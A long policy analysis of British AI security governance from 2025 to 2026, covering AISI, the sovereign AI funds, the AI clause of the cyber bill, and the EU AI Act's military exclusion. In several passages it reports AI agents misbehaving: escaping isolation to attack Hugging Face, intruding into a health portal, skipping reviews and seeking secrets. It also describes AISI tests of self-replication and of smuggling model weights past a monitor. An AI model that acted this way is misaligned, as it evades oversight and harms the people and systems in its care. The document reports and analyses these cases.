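Kyle renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, as Say recalls in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he spoke of risks to the British people, "their way of life, and the sovereignty and stability which underpins it". The passage is close to a textbook example of what Buzan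 and his co-authors describe, since it names several things under threat in one sentence. But Kyle didn't ask his audience for an exceptional measure, and he promised that testing was no barrier to market access and would not block innovation.

### What the renaming changed

Kyle dropped two subjects, bias and freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, in a letter that his department would deal with them elsewhere, through a competition for technical solutions to discrimination and through its work on AI assurance.

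Kyle also partnered AISI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess the scientific abilities of frontier models. AISI's new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crimes. Kyle told AISI to test models from any country, whether or not the developer had published the weights. Britain would share the results with allies but not with the public.

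AISI still had no legal powers and depended on agreements with developers. It also kept running the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report (2025), the scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which Britain had commissioned around the time of the Bletchley summit.

In the UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always prioritised (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

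Two research organisations objected, for different reasons. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the effects of AI on society, thought AISI's remit had become too narrow. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, told Say that the government had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope and might leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, which AISI was helping to produce, treats bias and discrimination as well-established harms.

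Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute in New York, worried that AISI would not be strict enough about security. Khlaaf (2025) read the partnership with Dstl as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that such models are open to cyberattack and that an adversary could extract sensitive training data from them. She feared superficial checks "under the banner of security" that would approve systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry. The government had given her some reason to worry, because the press release that renamed the institute also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, on using AI in public services.

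### AISI's research before and after

AISI's publications allow a rough check on Hogarth's claim. The table compares the 2023 remit with AISI's first technical post on its tests, published in May 2024, and with its work after the renaming.

| Subject | Remit of November 2023 | Tests published in May 2024 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Listed | Yes | A main subject, with more than 80 automated tests |
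| Chemistry and biology | Listed | Yes | A main subject, with some results published |
| Other crime | Barely mentioned | No | A main subject, with its own team |
| Autonomous systems and loss of control | Listed | Yes, as tests of AI agents | A main subject |
| Safeguards | Listed | Yes | Continued |
| Manipulation and wider social effects | Listed | No | Two main subjects |
| Bias and discrimination | Listed | No | Not among the main subjects |

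The evidence supports Hogarth fairly well. Bias was in the AI Security Institute's remit, but it was not one of the five subjects in the institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). One technical post is weak evidence about fifteen months of work, though, and staff may have studied bias without making it prominent. Birtwistle is clearly right about the remit. The government had promised an institute that would examine discrimination, then withdrew the promise while saying that nothing would change.

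The loss-of-control work grew. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes borrowing methods from nuclear and aviation safety, such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could cause it. The institute's researchers built fifty tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system noticing. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers self-replication and AI's ability to speed up AI research, alongside chemistry and biology.

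AISI's funding and research suggest that it was still committed to safety. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, had chosen its first 60 projects and raised £27 million with its partners. In April AISI's researchers published work on why models sometimes act against their users' wishes. They also found that an AI agent in a sealed test environment could work out which organisation was running the test and who the human operator was.

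Outsiders can't judge AISI's secret work. AISI has published results on chemistry and biology, but its research agenda gives no details of that work, and AISI says there that it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because they are sensitive. Khlaaf's fear is hardest to check in the unpublished work, because outsiders couldn't tell from AISI's publications if it had examined a model for the armed forces and passed it too easily.

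### From understanding AI to owning some of it

Liz Kendall, who followed Kyle as technology secretary, was less content than he was with only understanding models built by others. In her January *Speech at Bloomberg* (2026), she called AI the engine of economic power and of hard power. She repeated the phrase on 28 April at RUSI, the defence think tank, and built a fuller argument around it.

Kendall (2026) argues in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that countries pull ahead when they master the most important technology of their time, as they once did with navies, railways and power grids. AI is now that technology, and its abilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Control over it was also becoming more concentrated, with five companies holding 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 60% a year earlier. Kendall concludes that Britain had to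 reduce its dependence where it mattered most.

She used "AI sovereignty" to mean resilience in a few national priorities and leverage, rather than self-sufficiency. Britain would gain that leverage by becoming "an indispensable partner" in the global industry. Her best example was Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs run in almost every smartphone, because a country can bargain with something others can't do without. Kyle's testers could offer developers and allies knowledge, but a developer can manage without outside knowledge more easily than a phone maker can manage without Arm.

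The main instrument was Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that Kendall had launched earlier that month. It invests in British start-ups as a venture capital firm would. Each start-up can also get visa decisions within one working day and up to a million hours of processor time on public supercomputers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Kendall also counted £400 million that the Ministry of Defence had set aside for British innovation, including AI.

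Cosine, a London firm founded in 2023 and supported by Sovereign AI, plans to build a British model called Lumen Sovereign. It intends to train the model from scratch on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded British supercomputer, and have it ready for use by the end of 2026. Customers could run it on their own machines with no outside connection. In June the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and Leonardo UK joined the design phase, along with banks, BT and others (Tech.eu, *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model*, 2026).

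The named partners had only signed memoranda of understanding to help define what the model should do; they had not ordered it. "Frontier" is Cosine's own description of a model it had yet to train. The priority uses include testing computer defences, but also checking money-laundering alerts, reviewing legal documents and coordinating clinical trials. The state supplies computing time and the company decides what to build, so the project falls well short of a state programme for military use.

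The fund moved closer to the armed forces in November, when it invested in Agon, a start-up building a virtual battlefield for training and testing military AI. The government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund joined it in the $70 million funding round, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*. On 2 December Narayan announced the first contracts under a separate £180 million procurement programme. Arondite, a defence technology firm, received £3.1 million for software that lets the Ministry of Defence switch between suppliers' AI models without replacing the underlying systems, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. The ministry evidently expects to keep using models it doesn't own, and is paying to avoid being tied to any one of them.

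Cosine, BT, Leonardo and other firms want far more than this. In an open letter covered by ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, they asked for at least £20 billion over five years, forty times the original fund. They stood to receive some of the money, so the figure is hardly neutral.

### AI moves to the centre of government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the technology department in his first week. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AISI and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce close to his office and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. Online safety went to the culture department, and most of the science brief went to an enlarged business department.

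The government justified the move mainly by growth and the need to get civil servants using AI, which suggests that it was not meant to give AI security a higher priority. In the same reorganisation, the unit that screens foreign investment for national-security risks left the Cabinet Office for the business department. The prime minister would probably have kept that unit in the Cabinet Office if he had wanted to bring security work closer to himself.

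*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that the changes divided experts. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Their complaint has some force because the institute depends on scientists whom AI companies would gladly hire.

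Ministers' language hardened after the summer. In March, when an MP asked whether the government would publish an AI security strategy, Narayan cited a "science-led approach" to emerging risks (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 9 September, after the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI, Burnham told the Commons that AI posed risks to national security but might also help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

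Narayan went further in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He told developers to listen when their own scientists warn of serious dangers, and said, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", Tech.eu reports. The government had deliberately kept AISI out of release decisions in 2023, but now a minister was advising companies on them. He had no power to enforce that advice.

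Most of what he announced was defensive. Officials had used frontier models in two pilots to find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in government systems, and a central monitoring service had cut the average repair time from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Narayan and two other ministers would extend that work. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, would help develop ways to contain misbehaving AI agents. He also proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to cover loss of control.

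The autumn Budget funded the defensive side. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the industry trade association techUK, breaks down the AI security package as follows.

| Programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100 million laboratory | £165 million |
| AISI | £120 million |
| National centre for finding software weaknesses | £70 million |
| First phase of a National Cyber Shield | £60 million |

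These come to £415 million. Burnham's office gives a figure of £500 million, but for a broader purpose that includes protecting schools, hospitals and councils. By techUK's count, Sovereign AI and its procurement scheme received £140 million, equal to about a third of the security money. Kendall had talked in April about making Britain an "AI maker", but by the autumn the Treasury was spending more on protection from AI than on owning it.

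OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the biosecurity work up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. This is useful because researchers need access to a model to study what information about viruses it can produce. But it also makes a British security programme depend on gifts from two of the companies whose products it will examine, which is the kind of closeness Khlaaf objected to.

### Burnham's warning about self-improving AI

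On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister. He brought a letter from AISI about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement.

According to AISI, companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought this prospect "a lot closer in recent months". It also noted that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months with newer models, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. AISI saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns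 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, but said it remained "highly uncertain".

That caution is fair, because the hacking tests show how fast models are improving at one kind of work but don't show that a model can design its successor. AISI was combining the trend with what it knew of the companies' own practices, much of which it had learned from developers with an interest in seeming close to a breakthrough. Still, AISI had tested these systems for three years and had no commercial interest in exaggerating their progress.

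Burnham told the MPs that the world was near a "tipping point" and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. He wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their November summit, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong;
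- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Much of this seems to return to the approach taken at Bletchley. The danger in AISI's letter comes from the technology itself rather than an enemy, it concerns everyone, and the proposed answer is an agreement among governments. The second and third principles also resemble civil nuclear regulation, with its records and inspections.

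But loss of control had never left the British agenda. It was in the 2023 remit, and Kyle said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". AISI studied it both before and after its renaming. Burnham made it his main subject, whereas his predecessors had placed it well down in their speeches. The renaming did remove bias from the agenda, and it has not returned.

Loss of control is also a security matter. A parliamentarian writing for PoliticsHome argued that a superintelligent system would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other, and planned a bill to ban its development in Britain. On that view, the machine takes the place of the hostile state, and the distinction between accident and attack is no longer much help. Burnham himself did not separate the two. He told the same committee that attackers had used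 AI tools in a cyberattack that had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, although investigators didn't yet know who was behind it.

Burnham had described a grave threat, but the measures he proposed were mild. He asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, because laboratories were unlikely to open up voluntarily. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other governments, and AISI was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. He admitted that the world couldn't wait until November 2027. But the compact would need the agreement of the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, and Trump had already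 dismissed international guardrails.

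## What legal power the United Kingdom took over AI developers

When Burnham asked developers to be open about their models in November 2026, no British law obliged them to agree. Ministers could block the sale of an AI company, and a cyber security bill with a new clause on AI was nearly through Parliament. Labour had promised a law specifically on frontier models before it took office, but there still wasn't one.

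### Voluntary testing and the missing AI bill

AISI had trouble getting access to models almost from the start. In 2024 the Commons science and technology committee reported that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. Rowe notes in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused, because refusal broke the agreement made at Bletchley. Since these developers had broken no law, publicity was about the only penalty the committee could suggest.

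Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. Kyle said that November that a bill would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. No such bill had appeared by September 2026, under either Keir Starmer or Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. That month, AISI lost early access to American models for some weeks. A British legal duty to hand over models would have given developers a reason to resist Washington's request.

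Narayan told Reuters in August that he would consider a law requiring testing before release if that came to seem the best way to protect the public, but he didn't want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. Britain already had access to models before release, which he called "really, really unique" outside the United States. By the Labour conference a few weeks later he was more dismissive, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

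Narayan argued at the conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build such a system and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the copyright claim to lawyers. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other material, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime.

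Copyright also gives the state little control over training abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A developer can therefore train a model abroad and offer it to British customers without breaking the rule that Narayan relied on. Copyright also exists to protect authors and photographers, so it places no limit on how dangerous a model can be if the developer has paid for its training data.

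Backbenchers tried to fill the gap in the law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence, which it would define as a system able to do serious damage to national security. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors". Such bills seldom become law without government support, which this one lacked.

### Power over the sale of AI companies

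Ministers' strongest existing security power over AI companies comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022. It lets them examine a change of ownership or control and block it if they see a risk to national security, a term Parliament deliberately left undefined.

Buyers of companies in seventeen sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, had to notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes. A notifiable deal that goes ahead without approval is legally void. The AI category covered companies working on the identification of people, objects or events, on advanced robotics or on cyber security, so a frontier developer would probably fall into it through its cyber security work. Ministers can also call in deals that did not require notification, including purchases of assets such as designs and software. They can approve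 a deal, attach conditions, block it or order the parties to undo it. Anyone who disobeys risks a large fine or prison.

The first deal that ministers blocked involved technology close to AI. In July 2022 the business secretary stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. The sensor processes images on the chip that captures them, which helps a robot or drone react quickly, and the government feared military uses. Ministers could block the deal even though it was a licence of intellectual property and no company was being sold.

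Ministers could use the same power if a foreign buyer bid for Cosine, the London firm that plans to build a British frontier model. They could not use it to reverse Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because the Act goes back only to November 2020. The power also depends on a change of ownership, so ministers could not use it merely because Anthropic trained a more dangerous model or refused to show one to AISI. Like the 1954 American ban on foreign-controlled reactor companies, the Act restricts who can own a technology, but it doesn't require a licence to operate.

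### How AI entered the cyber bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to update 2018 rules that require operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and healthcare, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. Under the bill, regulators would also oversee many outside IT providers and most large data centres. They could designate an important supplier to any of these organisations as a "critical supplier" and regulate it directly, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*.

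None of this was specific to AI, and for months the government wanted to keep it that way. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, proposed that incident reports should record new kinds of failure involving machine learning, including failures that someone had stopped in time. The minister resisted such changes because the bill was meant to apply to any technology (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). On 20 May an MP asked in the Commons whether ministers would amend the bill to deal with AI, and a minister replied by praising AISI's voluntary work with developers (Westminster Brief).

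Sobel's "kill switch" amendment, which eleven MPs supported, would have let the secretary of state shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse a shutdown, but they could have challenged a decision in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government rejected the proposal. According to Mondaq, such a switch could work only with international agreement on its use. That objection is fair where a model runs in several countries, but weaker where the danger comes from a single British data centre.

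The argument changed after July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, responded by proposing three amendments on statutory powers for AISI. John Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience because the bill covered only twelve sectors, but ministers rejected a single regulator.

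The government proposed 64 amendments of its own, some of them concerning suppliers from hostile states. Ministers could order an essential service to stop using technology from a company they considered a national-security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows the government rewording the bill's power of direction so that it applies "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". An order to drop a supplier would bind the British customer but not the foreign company, which would lose that customer but could otherwise operate as before.

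### The AI clause of October 2026

On 19 October, a week after Narayan promised to strengthen the bill, the government tabled a new clause on AI. The Lords added it to the bill, and MPs debated the amended bill in late November. The bill is not known to have received royal assent by early December.

According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an AI developer based anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier under the bill if an energy company or a data centre uses its model. Making a powerful model is not enough on its own to bring a developer under the bill. The maker of an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, could also count as a critical supplier if someone else has built the energy company's system on top of it.

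Accounts differ on what the clause lets officials do. Smith describes a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to test their own models. Jack Miller of HelmGuard, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The two accounts are compatible if a loss of control triggers an investigation in which officials may inspect and test. But if Smith is right that officials could inspect without waiting for an incident, the power is much larger.

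Sector regulators decide which suppliers are critical. They may designate a supplier only if an incident affecting its supply would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life in at least part of the country. Ministers would set the detailed duties later, in regulations.

Smith expects ministers to be able to impose sanctions on a company that refuses to comply. The bill as introduced allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches. It is less certain whether the same maximum would apply to an investigation under the AI clause.

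Parts of the scheme would take effect only after royal assent. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government planned further regulations and a consultation with industry. The duties on developers are therefore unlikely to apply before 2027. The accompanying changes would also limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes.

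The clause comes closer to inspection, in the sense used in the nuclear laws, than anything AISI had before. It might allow British officials to examine a model, but no published account mentions a power to stop the model's training.

### An energy company that uses an American model

Suppose an electricity distributor in northern England maintains its software with an AI agent built on an American model. The agent installs an unapproved update, and 200,000 homes lose power.

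The distributor is already a regulated operator, so it has to report the incident. The bill as introduced allowed 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a full report. The distributor's regulators would then consider whether to designate the American developer as a critical supplier. They would have a good case for doing so, because a failure in the developer's product has just interrupted an essential service in part of the country. If they had designated the developer before that night, it would already have had its own duties.

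Because the distributor lost control of an agent, the government could use the AI clause to find out what went wrong. It might ask the distributor for the agent's logs, and then the developer for records of earlier tests. On Smith's reading, officials could also test the model or make the developer test it. If the developer refused, ministers could impose sanctions, but collecting a fine from a company with few British assets might be slow. The developer's wish to keep selling in Britain would probably be a stronger reason to comply.

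If an engineer had noticed the update and stopped it, the homes would have kept their power and there would be no incident to report. Miller objects that companies would report such near misses only voluntarily, if at all. His own company's agents had altered colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and one tried to obtain secrets from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. These failures were hidden fifty to a hundred steps into a task. Miller stands to benefit if companies watch their agents more closely, but his objection is sound because a warning is most useful before an outage.

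In a third version, the developer is training a much stronger model in Texas and has not sold it to anyone. The developer may have good reason to fear that the model will help people attack power grids. No British service uses the model, so the developer is not a supplier that can be designated. AISI can ask to see the model, as it has done with other models since 2023, but the developer can refuse.

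### Ten gaps and a separate regulator

On 18 November, a month after the government tabled the clause, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed "lack of statutory powers to access models" among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, summarises the committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*. The committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, had questioned Narayan and two other ministers in July (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

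The third version of the electricity example probably explains why the committee still saw a gap. The clause applies to a developer through its connection to an essential service, and perhaps only after something has gone wrong, whereas the committee wanted safeguards that apply while a system is under development. AISI would also still depend on voluntary cooperation, because the new powers, which were not yet in force, would belong to ministers and sector regulators.

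The table compares the bill with the ten weaknesses the committee identified. The right-hand column is an interpretation based on published accounts of the bill, and later regulations could change it.

| What the committee found missing | What the cyber bill would add |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and thresholds of risk | Nothing for frontier models |
| Legal powers to access models | Some access, through critical suppliers |
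| Independent checks of developers' safety claims | Possibly tests of a supplier's model |
| Adequate controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Little before a model reaches an essential service |
| Compulsory safety assessments before high-risk systems go into use | No general duty |
| Compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Incidents in regulated services, with near misses left voluntary |
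| Powers to restrict or halt unsafe development and use | Orders to British services to drop a supplier, but no power over training |
| Safeguards for models whose release nobody can reverse | None |
| Adequate liability and routes to redress | None |
| Adequate protection for whistleblowers | None |

MPs had heard developers promise not to release unsafe models, but each company used its own threshold for danger and judged whether its own model had crossed it. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discouraged staff from speaking up. This evidence supports the demand for independent checks, because a company that hides a problem from its own staff is unlikely to tell AISI about it voluntarily.

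The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, and for a new regulator that could:

- make developers let outsiders check what they claim about safety;
- call a temporary halt to dangerous training runs and tests;
- hold back a system's release or forbid it altogether;
- take a service offline if nobody can control its risks.

The committee's proposal would keep this regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Tarassenko had wanted to put AISI itself on a statutory footing, which would have given legal powers to the body that already has the expertise. A new regulator would have to compete for scarce specialists or borrow AISI's. But developers may talk more freely to scientists who cannot shut them down, and under the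 committee's proposal AISI would not have to judge a model that it had just helped the developer to fix.

A power to pause training could bind Cosine, which plans to train on a British supercomputer, and Google DeepMind for any training it does in London, but it would not directly affect training in the United States. The regulator's strongest power over American developers would be to prohibit or suspend a service in Britain, which would also deny British users the model. The committee recommended working towards an international convention, but said that Britain should not delay its own safeguards while it waited for one.

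These powers would go well beyond the cyber bill and would meet the definition of inspection. They would resemble the civil side of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act more than weapons control, because the committee also wanted published limits and a right to challenge them. It didn't propose secret models or state ownership. It expected safeguards to help business, and calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years if companies trust AI enough to adopt it.

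### Too much power, or too little

Smith objects mainly to how the government introduced the AI clause. Ministers tabled it at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes, and she expected one Monday in October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it, which is very little time for a power over companies anywhere in the world. MPs debated it in late November, but that may not have reassured her. When Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he replied, according to Miller, that he might have to write to her.

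Smith also fears that developers will keep their best models out of Britain. Companies there need American models to find software flaws before attackers do, and she cites research that found 7% of releases came to the UK late or not at all. That figure predates the clause, so it can't show the clause's effect. But a developer that faces an inspection because one electricity company bought its product might well refuse to sell to electricity companies, and the organisations the bill is meant to protect would lose a useful defence.

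Other critics think the government has done too little. After Narayan's speech on 12 October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he had announced "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She feared that even the duty to report incidents would fall on the victims, the operators of essential services, rather than on the AI companies. The clause tabled a week later partly answered her complaint, because the bill can now cover a developer as a supplier. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that compulsory reporting would achieve little unless companies could see what their agents were doing. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian health portal had taken months to come to light.

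Smith and the critics on the other side can both be right about the clause, because its effect depends largely on regulations that ministers have not yet written. Ministers could require every large model supplier to the power grid to submit to testing, or they could ask only for a report after a blackout. Parliament can normally approve or reject such regulations but not amend them, which strengthens Smith's complaint about scrutiny.

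The government says the details will follow consultation with industry and that it will legislate further where necessary. It has not explained how it would prevent developers from withholding models. It is not known to have replied to the committee by early December. Governments usually take about two months to answer such a report, so a reply would be due around mid-January 2027.

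## The European Union's exclusion of military and national-security uses

While British ministers were still arguing over how much control of AI to put into a cyber security bill, the European Union already had a much broader law, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act treats AI mainly as a product. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems in fields such as policing and border control, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes, so an intelligence service can use AI in ways that the Act forbids elsewhere.

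The exclusion covers the use of AI for security, but not the danger that AI may pose to security. A commercial chatbot that can help a terrorist make a nerve agent endangers national security, but the Act still applies to it because its developer sells it for civil purposes.

### What Article 2(3) leaves out

Article 2(3) has three parts, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in full. Under the first, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. The second contains the main exclusion, for military and national-security uses. The third extends this exclusion to systems that stay outside the EU when only their results are used there. For example, if an American company used AI in Virginia to analyse satellite images and sent a list of suspected missile sites to the Polish defence ministry, the Act would apply to neither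 the company nor the ministry.

Most of the legal argument concerns the main exclusion, where the wording matters a good deal:

- **"Where and in so far"** ties the exclusion to a particular sale or use. The same software can be outside the Act when an army runs it and inside the Act when a hospital does.
- **"Exclusively"** means that a supplier who also sells a system for one civil purpose has to comply with the Act.
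- **"With or without modification"** lets an army adapt a civil product, or use it as it comes, without bringing its own use under the Act.
- **"Regardless of the type of entity"** gives a private contractor working for an intelligence service the same exclusion as the service itself. Equally, an army that lends its software to a humanitarian mission loses the exclusion for that work.

The legislators explained the exclusion in a recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret an EU law. None of their reasons depends on military or intelligence uses of AI being safe. *Recital 24*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. It also describes public international law as a better framework for military AI because that law regulates lethal force. It justifies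 the national-security exclusion by citing the security services' operational needs and the national rules that already govern them.

### How national security entered the text

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a much narrower exclusion in April 2021, covering only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The member governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, added national security within months. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-liberties group in The Hague, traces the addition to a compromise text by Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency. Slovenia presented the text to the other delegations on 30 November 2021, and France, which held the presidency next, opened a discussion of it on 11 January 2022, according to a Council of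 the EU record (2022).

France became the exclusion's firmest defender. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position. France also had an industrial interest in military AI, since its armed forces bought from French AI companies.

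The Council settled its negotiating position on the day the French representative spoke. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, it included the exemptions because "a number of Member States" wanted them. Germany was less prominent than France, but AlgorithmWatch's *How the German government decided not to protect people against the risks* criticises its government for going along with a draft that contradicted the coalition agreement.

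The European Parliament and human-rights groups wanted tighter limits. A week before the final talks, Amnesty International urged governments to regulate how national-security, police and migration authorities use AI, in *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023). The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after more than 37 hours, and member states' ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. A source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle over the exclusion was among the toughest and that the Parliament had lost it.

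Slovenia's draft excluded AI "developed or used" exclusively for the listed purposes, so a supplier might have argued that a system built for spies stayed outside the Act for good. The final text drops "developed", so the exclusion depends on the purpose of each sale and use. This partly answers ECNL's objection that nobody can say in advance what a technology is exclusively for. ECNL's example was Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that was nominally for national security but that governments also allegedly used, and abused, for law enforcement. Under the final text, the Act would cover police use of such a tool against ordinary crime if the tool counted as AI. But the user still decides, at least initially, how to describe the purpose.

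### One system and four uses

Suppose a company builds an AI system that ranks short messages by urgency, and an army buys it to decide which wounded soldiers to evacuate first. If the company has no other customers, neither it nor the army has duties under the Act, even though the company is a private business.

The company then offers the same system to hospitals for sorting emergency patients, a use the Act treats as high-risk. Because the system now has a civil purpose as well as a military one, the company must make sure it complies with the Act. The hospitals also have duties as users, but the army's use remains excluded.

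Later, the army passes its original version to a police force, which uses it to rank emergency calls. Recital 24 makes the police responsible for making the system comply with the Act, even if they use it only temporarily. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, think a repurposed military system would probably count as high-risk and need the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules. They see no guarantee that this would happen in practice. The police may know little about how the system works, because the company never had to write the documentation that the Act requires for a civil product.

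Finally, an intelligence service buys the hospital version and uses it to rank tips about a possible attack. The Act does not cover that use, although the company still has to comply for its civil customers.

| Use | Supplier's position | User's position |
|---|---|---|
| Sold only to an army | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| Sold also to hospitals | Must comply | Hospitals must comply, but the army need not |
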